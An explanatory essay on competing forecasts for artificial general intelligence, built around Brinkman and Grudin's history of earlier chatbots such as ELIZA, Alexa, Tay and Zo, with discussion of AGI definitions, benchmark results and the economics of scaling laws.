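# Will artificial general intelligence come through acceleration, after a pause, or not before a plateau like that of earlier chatbots?

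## The three forecasts and what they mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods will lead to it and how soon, and some want to slow or stop the work before that is settled. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) sorts these views into three expectations. Donald Brinkman worked at Mojang Studios, a Microsoft-owned game studio, and Jonathan Grudin at the University of Washington's Information School. They finished the text around the end of 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of it concerns an older chatbot, Microsoft's Zo (2016–2019).

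The paper lists three views near the end. Some people believe AI "will accelerate and race toward artificial general intelligence". Others, including some AI experts, advocate a pause in research and development. Still others expect generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, to repeat the history of conversational agents, "making advances but not living up to expectations". A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language.

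Brinkman and Grudin gave no dates or probabilities, but they did make a claim about causes. They granted that developers were already addressing the lack of broad or deep knowledge that had held earlier chatbots back. However, they wrote that "even when depth and breadth were not at issue, impediments arose." They also allowed that the remaining difficulties could disappear if AGI does arrive.

### The technology in question

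ChatGPT and its rivals are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the values slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the correct continuation. The network learns facts about Shakespeare or tax law because they help it predict the text, without anyone entering them one by one.

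A network fresh from pretraining can continue text but isn't yet trained to answer questions, so developers next use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. For the first ChatGPT, the scores reflected people's preferences between answers. Developers later added tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests, and from late 2024 they sold models that write out long stretches of working before they answer. OpenAI credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Brinkman and Grudin, who wrote before most of this, called LLMs "prediction engines" that neither reflect nor learn, and placed them at the level of a reptile. Their claim about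 reflection now looks wrong, but whether LLMs learn is still disputed, since a model's numerical values normally stay fixed once training ends.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Most of that growth comes from two trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", though they warn that every factor is uncertain.

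Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute need not mean tenfold yearly growth in ability. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the step before, ability rises by one step a year, in a straight line. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it rises exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Much of the disagreement between people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau is about where AI falls in that range.

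Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark loses its value once it saturates, meaning that models score near the top, or once its problems have leaked into the training text. Both happen quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Language models drafted the report, and its human authors checked it.

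### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many subjects a system can handle, and depth is how far it can go into each. Brinkman and Grudin used breadth and depth to sort conversational agents into types. They counted one message from the user and one reply as an exchange.

| Type | Focus | Length of a session | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent assistants | Broad, shallow | 1–3 exchanges | Siri, Cortana, Alexa, Google Assistant |
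| Task-focused chatbots | Narrow, deep | 3–7 exchanges | Domino's pizza bot, customer-service bots |
| Virtual companions | Broad, deep | Unlimited | ELIZA, Tay, Xiaoice, Zo, Replika, ChatGPT, Bard |

The comparison between generative AI and its predecessors rests on the bottom row, which groups ChatGPT with Zo and ELIZA. ELIZA, a 1965 program, turned the user's own words into questions and, as Brinkman and Grudin say, "knew almost nothing". So "deep" in this table must describe the conversation the designers wanted, one that could go anywhere and last as long as the user liked, rather than the program's knowledge. In the passage about the three expectations, the same two words refer to knowledge.

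The shift matters because the argument depends on agents that had enough knowledge and still disappointed people. Task-focused bots are the best examples. A bot that takes pizza orders needs little knowledge and can be given all of it, yet few such bots thrived, because they cost far more to build and maintain than their makers had expected. Companion bots are weaker evidence, since a lack of knowledge could explain much of their trouble.

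### Two kinds of plateau

"Not living up to expectations" could mean a capability plateau, in which AI systems stop getting much more capable, or a usefulness plateau, in which they keep improving but their use, revenue or effects fall short of what people expected.

Brinkman and Grudin expected a plateau in usefulness. Their forecast includes "advances", and they headed their conclusion "Follow the revenue". The chatbot Zo talked with more than a million people, but its team found no income to offset the cost of running it and fending off abuse. That could have happened even while the technology was improving.

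Much of the current debate is about capability instead. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) drew up five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and explored capability plateaus among other pathways. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that progress will soon flatten out near human level, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. But they expect it to remain difficult to predict when progress will plateau, and at what level.

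Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then is deployed in widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. In a capability plateau, new capabilities stop appearing, while a usefulness plateau occurs somewhere between a capability's first existence and its measurable effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

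AI's capability and its usefulness can plateau separately. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, a delay that would have looked like a plateau in usefulness at the time. (Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.) Usefulness could also keep growing after capability stops improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if no model ever became more capable than the best current one. This calculation extends a recent trend a long way, but it shows why someone who doubts that capability will keep improving can still expect AI's economic effects to grow.

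### How the forecasts overlap

A pause is a decision by one company, the industry or governments, whereas acceleration and a plateau are outcomes. People who call for a pause are mostly saying what should happen, so someone can expect acceleration and want a pause for that reason.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its short timelines, publicly treats both acceleration and a pause as possible routes to AGI. On 5 August 2026, its members published proposals for domestic regulation in "How to pace the US frontier". Eleven days later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, gave new forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". These forecasts assume no pause, so if governments imposed one, a later arrival of AGI would not count against them.

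Events in autumn 2026 followed the same pattern. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with record scores, then abandoned the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, while AI executives jointly called for slower research. Shelving a release is a much smaller step than halting development, but fast progress prompted it.

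A plateau in usefulness could also cause a plateau in capability, because growth in compute depends heavily on spending, and investors who see no return may stop funding it. Sarma and colleagues write that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could start another "AI winter", a period in which research advances dwindle. These causes might be hard to tell apart from outside, since model scores would level off whether the method had reached its limit, the money had run out, or a government had intervened.

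The three forecasts leave out the possibility that AGI arrives with progress continuing at its present pace. People who expect AI to "accelerate and race" to AGI predict both that progress will speed up and that AGI will arrive.

### What counts as AGI

In the early decades of the field, the goal included manual work. Marvin Minsky of MIT, whom Brinkman and Grudin quote, wanted a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car and have a fight. Most current definitions leave out physical tasks, but they differ over whom the AI must match, on how much of the work, and at what price.

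Genewein and colleagues set a low bar for AGI, the median human. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a much higher one, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". Superintelligence, which the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a step above that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, has the most detailed wording.

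| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | On which work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale; costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run |
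| AI Futures Project | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |

Neither of the two demanding definitions is stricter in every respect. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of performance, that of a top expert, while the Forecasting Research Institute uses the 90th percentile. But a system that exists only inside a laboratory and is extremely expensive to run could meet the AI Futures Project's definition and not the institute's. The institute also requires every occupation, so a system that falls short in just one would not count as AGI. The institute's post is not quite consistent, since a footnote describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

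The forecasting site Metaculus uses a definition that is too strict in one way and too loose in another. It includes robotics, which makes the target harder than an AI that can do remote office jobs. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that it requires neither long projects nor new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, which differ widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour.

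GPT-6 Astra is a convenient test case. At its launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole workflow. If "most" means more than half, only the first score meets the charter's threshold. Neither score is a comparison with people doing the same tasks, which the charter also requires.

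Whether AI already meets the median-human standard for AGI is arguable. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which discard that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound. Genewein and colleagues, whose report counts hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts among AI's recent results, describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)".

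The answer is much clearer under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Astra is on sale, as the definition requires, but a model that fails four in ten realistic office tasks is very unlikely to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the work in every desk job. Benchmark designers pick hard tasks, so the percentages don't measure how much of a normal working day Astra could handle, but the gap is wide. The same failures also rule out Astra matching top experts at virtually everything.

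People who argued over Astra in public often skipped this step. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived without defining it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such declarations confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The term once mattered legally to OpenAI because an earlier agreement with Microsoft tied a contractual trigger to it. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had that legal role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

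## Why earlier chatbots fell short, and the forecast drawn from them

The expectation that generative AI will repeat the history of chatbots grew out of several years of work by Jonathan Grudin. In 2019 he and Richard Jacques published *Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence*, which sorted conversational agents by breadth and depth. (A humbot is a chatbot backed by people who take over difficult requests.) *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023) extended the history to LLMs in March 2023, as OpenAI was releasing GPT-4. In Grudin's account, one kind of chatbot after another launched to great excitement, improved slowly and earned little.

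### From ELIZA to the Loebner Prize

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT designed ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist who used Carl Rogers's methods. According to Slater (2022), in *Chatbots*, it kept a conversation going by combining questions with evasive generalities. In Grudin's example, a user types "Who was Sylvia Plath?" and gets back a question about whether Plath reminds them of their mother. ELIZA could respond this way on any subject because it needed no knowledge of it. The effect was strong enough that one of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private.

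Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had moved into computer science, took a different approach with PARRY. He thought of a belief as both an idea and an emotion, and designed PARRY to reproduce a paranoid patient's chains of inference. PARRY passed a fairly rigorous Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages and try to tell programs from people. Colby also built a business that used PARRY to train therapists.

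Neither man was trying to reach a mass market, so it would be odd to call either program a failed product. But many observers took ELIZA as a sign that human-level AI was close, and governments put large sums into the field. Weizenbaum thought these observers had misunderstood his program. When the expected results didn't arrive, disappointment set in and an AI winter followed.

From 1991 to 2019, an annual contest called the Loebner Prize awarded cash and a gold medal to the program that judges found most human. Hundreds of teams entered, and they became good at hiding what their programs didn't know. Jabberwacky, which won in 2005 and 2006 and later went online as Cleverbot, stored messages from earlier conversations along with people's replies. When it received a new message, it searched as many as a billion of these pairs for a similar one and returned the reply a person had once given.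 Kuki, the most successful entrant, won five times between 2013 and 2019. It could reason a little about physical objects, for example deducing that people don't eat houses.

People enjoyed these programs. Brinkman and Grudin cite a 2015 comparison by Hill, Ford and Farreras, which found that conversations with Cleverbot ran longer than typical instant-message conversations between people, and that 80% of the Cleverbot exchanges contained profanity, compared with 15% of the human ones. But Grudin counts hundreds of attempts at this kind of agent over the decades, few of which survived and none of which was a strong commercial success. The makers of Cleverbot and Kuki earned money from licences, consulting and partnerships. Hugging Face started with a companion bot that detected emotions, then dropped it and turned to tools for machine-learning developers.

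### Siri and Alexa

Apple's Siri caused a sensation in 2011 because it gave useful factual responses to almost any simple request. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung followed with their own assistants. Within a few years, Grudin writes, the assistants' capabilities were clearly plateauing. They could play music, set alarms, give the weather and control some household devices, but they didn't progress to more complex tasks, and they also plateaued commercially.

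Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 people who used such assistants and found their expectations "dramatically out of step" with how the systems worked. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem was, but Grudin reports that other peer-reviewed studies from 2016 to 2018 had similar results. People settled for simple uses or stopped using the assistants.

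This was expensive for Amazon. It sold its Echo speakers cheaply, hoping owners would shop by voice or pay for extra services. According to Mobile World Live, the Wall Street Journal compared this to selling razor handles cheaply and making money on the blades. But owners mostly used free functions, such as alarms and weather forecasts. One former senior employee feared Amazon had hired about 10,000 people and built only "a smart timer", according to Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business*.

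None of the reported losses is for Alexa alone. The Journal's figure of more than $25 billion for 2017 to 2021 covers Amazon's whole devices business, including Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells. Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars* notes that the figure came from internal documents and unnamed people. It is consistent with the annual operating loss of over $5 billion that Fortune (2022) gives for the same division. Business Insider reported an operating loss of more than $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022 alone, but for a unit that also included the Prime Video streaming service. Tech Newsday's *Alexa dubbed colossal failure and a squandered opportunity* (2022) adds that Alexa accounted for most of that loss. Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure,' On Pace To Lose $10 Billion* repeats a headline that attributed a projected 2022 loss to Alexa, although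 the projection was for Amazon's hardware team. The reports do agree that Alexa had no lasting source of revenue, and the devices division was to bear the largest share of the roughly 10,000 job cuts Amazon planned in November 2022.

Grudin attributes the assistants' trouble largely to revenue. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work contributed to the technology behind them, blamed their lack of understanding. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Katz said he was proud of the assistants but also called them "incredibly stupid". His example was a robot helping someone to pack. If the person says that a book won't fit in a box "because it is too small", the robot has to work out that "it" means the box, whereas if the last word were "big", "it" would mean the book. People resolve this without effort because they know how books and boxes behave,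 and Katz argued that the machines of 2019 had no such knowledge. If he was right, Alexa earned little because it could do little, and we can't infer from its losses how a much more capable assistant would sell.

### The task-bot boom of 2016

After it became clear that assistants would not book restaurants or handle service requests, developers tried to build narrower bots for those tasks. In August 2015 Facebook announced M, a Messenger chatbot meant to make purchases, arrange travel and reserve tables. In the first months of 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the messaging company LINE launched platforms for building bots. The consulting firm Gartner predicted that 80% of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020 and that chatbots would power 85% of customer-service interactions by 2022. By the end of 2017 the platforms' operators were reporting around a million bots.

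The enthusiasm collapsed in early 2018, and Grudin treats Facebook's M as the clearest example of why. Facebook released M to a small number of people and had human staff complete whatever the software couldn't. It planned to study these exceptions and automate them one by one, but there were too many. Facebook shut M down in January 2018, months after releasing it. Other bots did worse, and 70% of those on Messenger reportedly couldn't answer simple questions. Mumbrella's *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016* cites the product designer Dave Feldman, who thought chatbots had taken on several hard problems at once.

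Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, describe assistants in which a crowd of workers helps to write the replies as more robust than automated ones, but slower and more expensive. They built their own system to avoid this trade-off by reusing earlier answers and learning to approve replies automatically. A company that wanted a bot to replace low-paid staff had little reason to accept one that still needed workers. Grudin mentions one customer who was unhappy to learn that it would have to keep people in the loop and also employ well-paid engineers to maintain the software.

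He also describes three bots that their owners closed even though, in his judgement, they suited their tasks perfectly and worked well, "even brilliantly". An airline retired its check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, because it received so much sexual abuse. Another bot had endorsements from small businesses but gained customers too slowly to pay for its team. The third bot's team spent years trying to automate a single task fully before finding that the market was too small.

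The argument relies heavily on these three bots, but there is little evidence for them. Grudin doesn't name them, and he acknowledges that accounts of what happened to such projects are mostly anecdotal, because companies seldom discuss their failures and platform owners control the adoption figures. Nobody knows what proportion of the million bots failed, or whether it was higher than for other new software.

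### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay often repeated and elaborated on what people typed, and a coordinated group of trolls used this to make it produce racist and sexually explicit posts. Microsoft withdrew it after sixteen hours. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay produced more than 93,000 tweets while it was public, too many for staff to have checked each one first. Cleverbot also produced offensive remarks when users steered it towards them, but its owners left it running. Grudin concludes that the risk grows with the prominence of the company, which is a problem for a firm that hopes to offer a chatbot to everyone.

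Later in 2016 Microsoft launched Zo on Facebook Messenger and other messaging services, presenting it as a quirky 21-year-old woman. Its engineers had collected more than 80 million pairs of statements and replies from public discussion forums, removed personal information and paraphrased the text to obscure where it came from. When a user typed "hello, how are you", Zo searched the collection for similar statements, much as a search engine looks for web pages. A machine-learning model ranked the results and selected one, and Zo returned the reply paired with that statement.

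This let Zo cover the same range of topics as the forums, from relationships and politics to food and travel, and some users insisted that people must be writing the replies. But Zo was inconsistent, because different strangers had written the stored replies and it kept nothing of a conversation except a few keywords, such as names and colours. Its replies could express love for a musician and later hatred for the same one. An editorial team made some of Zo's stated preferences stable by deleting pairs that contradicted them and promoting pairs that agreed.

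Zo relied mainly on retrieval for its replies, but its software chose among four kinds of processor for each message. Chat processors found or generated ordinary conversation. Block processors detected problematic messages and returned a prepared deflection, followed by a timeout if the user persisted. Editorial processors gave prepared answers to common, harmless questions, such as Zo's age. Skills processors ran games and other structured routines, and the team released a new skill every week.

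Blocking became a major job. The list of words and phrases that triggered it grew to more than 100,000 entries. Because words such as "sausage", "shoot" and "weed" have innocent uses, the team also had to add software that examined the context. When users replaced letters with digits to get past the filters, the team joined the forums where trolls traded such tricks. At one point Zo was checking messages backwards for hidden insults.

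Members of two of these forums, 4chan and 8chan, organised an attack that lasted six days. Monitors detected it when the word "Tay" suddenly grew in their word clouds, which show the most frequent words in users' messages in the largest type. Over 900 people took part and sent almost 200,000 messages. The team blocked new lines of attack as they appeared and eventually won, without a collapse comparable to Tay's. The defence required staff around the clock, and Brinkman and Grudin say that the work also affected employees' mental health.

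Trolls made Zo less useful as well as more expensive. When a user seemed suicidal, Zo offered a link to a helpline. Trolls faked distress to send emergency services out on false alarms, so the team had to remove the feature.

### What Zo's users wanted

Brinkman and Grudin wanted to know why people talked to Zo. From the roughly one million people who had done so in its first year, they selected 2,000, with 500 from each of four messaging services. They balanced the sample to include light and heavy users and people from different parts of the year. A team of nine then read 100 complete logs and identified seven main motivations.

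For each of the 2,000 users, three randomly chosen judges read the whole log and picked a motivation. If they disagreed, the organisers added judges one at a time, up to seven, until three agreed. Three judges eventually agreed for 93% of users. Brinkman and Grudin take that as support for their categories, but the first three judges agreed on only 20% of users, and 30% of cases needed six or seven judges. Seven people picking labels at random would produce three matching labels more than a third of the time. The agreement is well above chance, but many of the classifications were narrowly decided.

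About a quarter of the users tried Zo briefly and left. The rest divided as follows.

| Motivation | Share of interested users | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 16.7% | 3.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72.2 |
| Skills (games and similar) | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40.0 |
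| Adult (sexual or romantic) | 10.1% | 5.1 | 24.1 | 90.2 |
| Companionship | 9.2% | 8.8 | 18.5 | 127.0 |
| Abuse | 4% | 4.6 | 12.3 | 46.0 |

About 30% of the interested users engaged in trolling, adult talk or abuse. (Brinkman and Grudin's table gives 10.1% for abuse, but their text gives 4%, and only the lower figure makes the shares add up to about 100%.) Because the analysts balanced the sample, the share among Zo's million users could be different, but it was clearly large enough to be a problem.

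The team had thought of skills, meaning games and other features, as a main attraction, and was surprised that the people who came for them used Zo least. Brinkman and Grudin point out that this is only a correlation, and that people less attracted to Zo may have drifted towards the games.

They also found that the tenth of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones than average. Grudin suggests the reason may be that someone could pour out their hopes to Zo for hours and find the next day that it remembered none of them.

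That explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. Someone who had one very long conversation and never returned has a very long average session, while someone with twenty sessions will usually have had some short ones. The users with the longest averages will therefore tend to be people with few sessions, even if length has no effect on whether anyone returns. This can't explain why the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions than average. However, users who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges a session and ten sessions each, both well above average, even though Zo's memory was no better for them than for anyone else.

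Microsoft retired Zo in 2019, after 100 million exchanges. Use was steady, with new users replacing the many who left. Grudin attributes the decision to maintenance costs and the lack of a revenue model. He writes that the persona was good at holding people's attention, but that nobody trusted Zo to advise them on what to buy.

In most of these cases, an agent's ability to keep talking was quite separate from how much it knew.

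| Type of agent | Breadth | Depth | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA and PARRY | Any topic for ELIZA, one simulated patient for PARRY | Long conversations, almost no knowledge | Expectations far beyond what the programs could do |
| Loebner Prize programs | Any topic | Long conversations, little knowledge | Little revenue beyond licences, consulting and partnerships |
| Siri and Alexa | Broad | Shallow | Capabilities levelled off, and users kept to simple, free functions |
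| Task-focused bots | One task | Good on routine cases, poor on exceptions | Cost of upkeep and human backup, abuse, too few customers |
| Tay | Any topic | Could converse, with no grasp of what it repeated | Trolls, within sixteen hours |
| Zo | Any topic | Long conversations, little expertise or memory | Cost of policing and upkeep, no revenue |

### From the history to the forecast

Brinkman and Grudin compress their inference into a couple of sentences. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

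1. Lack of broad or deep knowledge held many earlier chatbots back, and the developers of generative AI are fixing that.
2. Some earlier chatbots already had enough breadth and depth for their purpose.
3. These chatbots failed anyway, because of running costs, the work of policing abuse, poor memory or missing revenue.
4. More knowledge would not have removed those obstacles.
5. So generative AI could know far more than its predecessors and still fall short of expectations.

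A single good example would be enough to support this modest conclusion. The forecast that generative AI *will* disappoint also assumes that it faces these obstacles in a similarly severe form and that its developers won't overcome them. Grudin didn't make that forecast. In March 2023 he wrote that prediction was not possible and pointed out that OpenAI had raised billions from outside investors. Amazon and Twitter had survived for years without profit, so OpenAI might also have time to solve its problems. By the end of that year, Brinkman and Grudin were more doubtful about the finances and questioned whether subscriptions could cover the cost of generative AI.

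The first problem is the claim that some chatbots had enough breadth and depth. Alexa was shallow by Grudin's own classification. M had only a few kinds of task, but it lacked depth, because it couldn't deal with exceptions that someone who knew those tasks thoroughly could have handled. The bot whose team spent years trying to remove the humans lacked depth for the same reason. The remaining examples are the airline's check-in assistant, the small-business bot and perhaps Zo. The airline's assistant is the best of them, because it did its job and abuse ended it.

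Zo is a weaker example because its depth, like ELIZA's, was in conversation. *Conversational Agents* (2022), a survey of the field, defines a chatbot as a system for casual talk on many topics that people don't generally expect to give precise information, and Zo fits that definition. People may pay for a system that can debug their software or check a contract even if they wouldn't pay for one that chats about pop stars, so Zo's failure to make money doesn't show whether a system that does such work would fail too. Brinkman and Grudin recognise this difference, writing that productivity and skills such as coding were the main attractions of early generative AI.

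However, a system that offers expert answers faces expectations that Zo largely avoided. Users didn't expect a 21-year-old persona to know everything, and Zo could change the subject by asking what they thought of its yellow hat, which a system consulted for its expertise can't do. Grudin argues that LLMs were the first conversational agents of this broad kind to promise accuracy, so people would hold their mistakes against them. More knowledge can raise users' expectations faster than it improves performance, in which case the gap between the two that Luger and Sellen found would persist even in more capable systems.

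More knowledge would also probably have removed some of the obstacles. Zo's 100,000 trigger entries were a substitute for understanding. Software that could tell a recipe from an innuendo would need a much shorter list, so this part of the work should shrink as language models improve. Brinkman and Grudin reply, in effect, that Microsoft was still writing filters by hand for Bing Chat, its LLM-based successor to Zo, and that this effort would probably never end. Attackers also get better tools. A former colleague of Grudin's who ran a team fighting spam and phishing told him that criminals were already using ChatGPT to overwhelm existing defences.

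Memory supports Brinkman and Grudin's argument better. A chatbot trained on a great deal of general text may still have no information about the person using it, and more such training won't provide it. Developers can store past conversations, but privacy law restricts what they may collect, and users may hold back once they realise that a court could obtain the record, for example in a divorce case. These limits would also apply to a very intelligent system.

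Microsoft built Zo's sister chatbots, Xiaoice in China, Rinna in Japan and Ruuh in India, on the same technology. It retired Ruuh in 2019 but spun off Xiaoice and Rinna in 2020. Xiaoice reportedly had hundreds of millions of users and delivered a televised weather forecast, and a Japanese chain of shops used Rinna to offer discounts to customers. Two of the four chatbots thus survived with much the same technical limits as Zo. This supports Brinkman and Grudin's view that knowledge didn't decide the outcome. It also suggests that the obstacles that ended Zo depended on its market and the business around it. If so, they are a poor guide to what will happen to a different product with different customers.

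Brinkman and Grudin acknowledge that the challenges "could melt away" if AGI arrives. This seems right for exceptions and policing, because people already do both jobs and AGI would by definition be able to do them. The obstacles therefore give little reason to think AGI is impossible. At most, they could delay it if disappointing revenue led investors to stop funding research.

Even a chatbot with human-level intelligence behind it may be too expensive to run, and M is a rough example. A person took over whenever its software failed, but Facebook still closed it, presumably because paying someone to handle every exception made no sense for a free messaging service. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system at that price could handle every exception M met and still be too expensive for tasks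 such as booking a table.

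## The case that current methods will stall

The obstacles that ended Zo and Facebook's M were largely commercial. Some researchers make a more basic claim, that today's methods will stop producing large gains before anyone reaches AGI. In the best version of their argument, LLMs have improved because developers repeatedly multiplied the computation, the training text, and the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. If each new gain needs a bigger multiple than the last, progress will slow once companies can't afford the next multiple.

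### Who expects this

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He expects a different method to succeed, with systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and predict the results of their own actions. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to pursue this method.

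In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more optimistic about current methods. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, still lacked a lot, including a lasting memory of what people tell them. But he considered these problems solvable, so he predicted years of hard work rather than a plateau.

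Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most precise forecast. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, he expected perhaps a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought scaling might matter about half as much as before, though he said someone could find a new way to scale.

Many academics share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published that March. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, which is close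 to Marcus's view.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and around a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, with about 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% figure may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 answers. Someone could also expect scaling to bring years of further gains and still fall short of AGI, so the figure isn't a forecast of a plateau.

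### Pretraining gets more expensive

Developers track pretraining by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. In 2020 a team at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, led by Jared Kaplan, found that loss falls as a power law of compute. The general form is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. Researchers estimate A and α from experiments. Kaplan's team fitted its curve without a floor and found that α was about 0.05.

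With that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much. Each equal reduction also takes a larger increase in compute than the one before. Going from a loss of 1.0 to 0.9 takes 8 times as much compute, from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 11 times, and from 0.8 to 0.7 takes 14 times. Together, the three steps take about 1,250 times as much.

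These costs seemed to be constraining developers by 2025. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. OpenAI then used ten times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, and later quietly retired GPT-4.5.

However, a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could use written-out reasoning productively, scored about 0.91. OpenAI reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to 40% to over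 45%.

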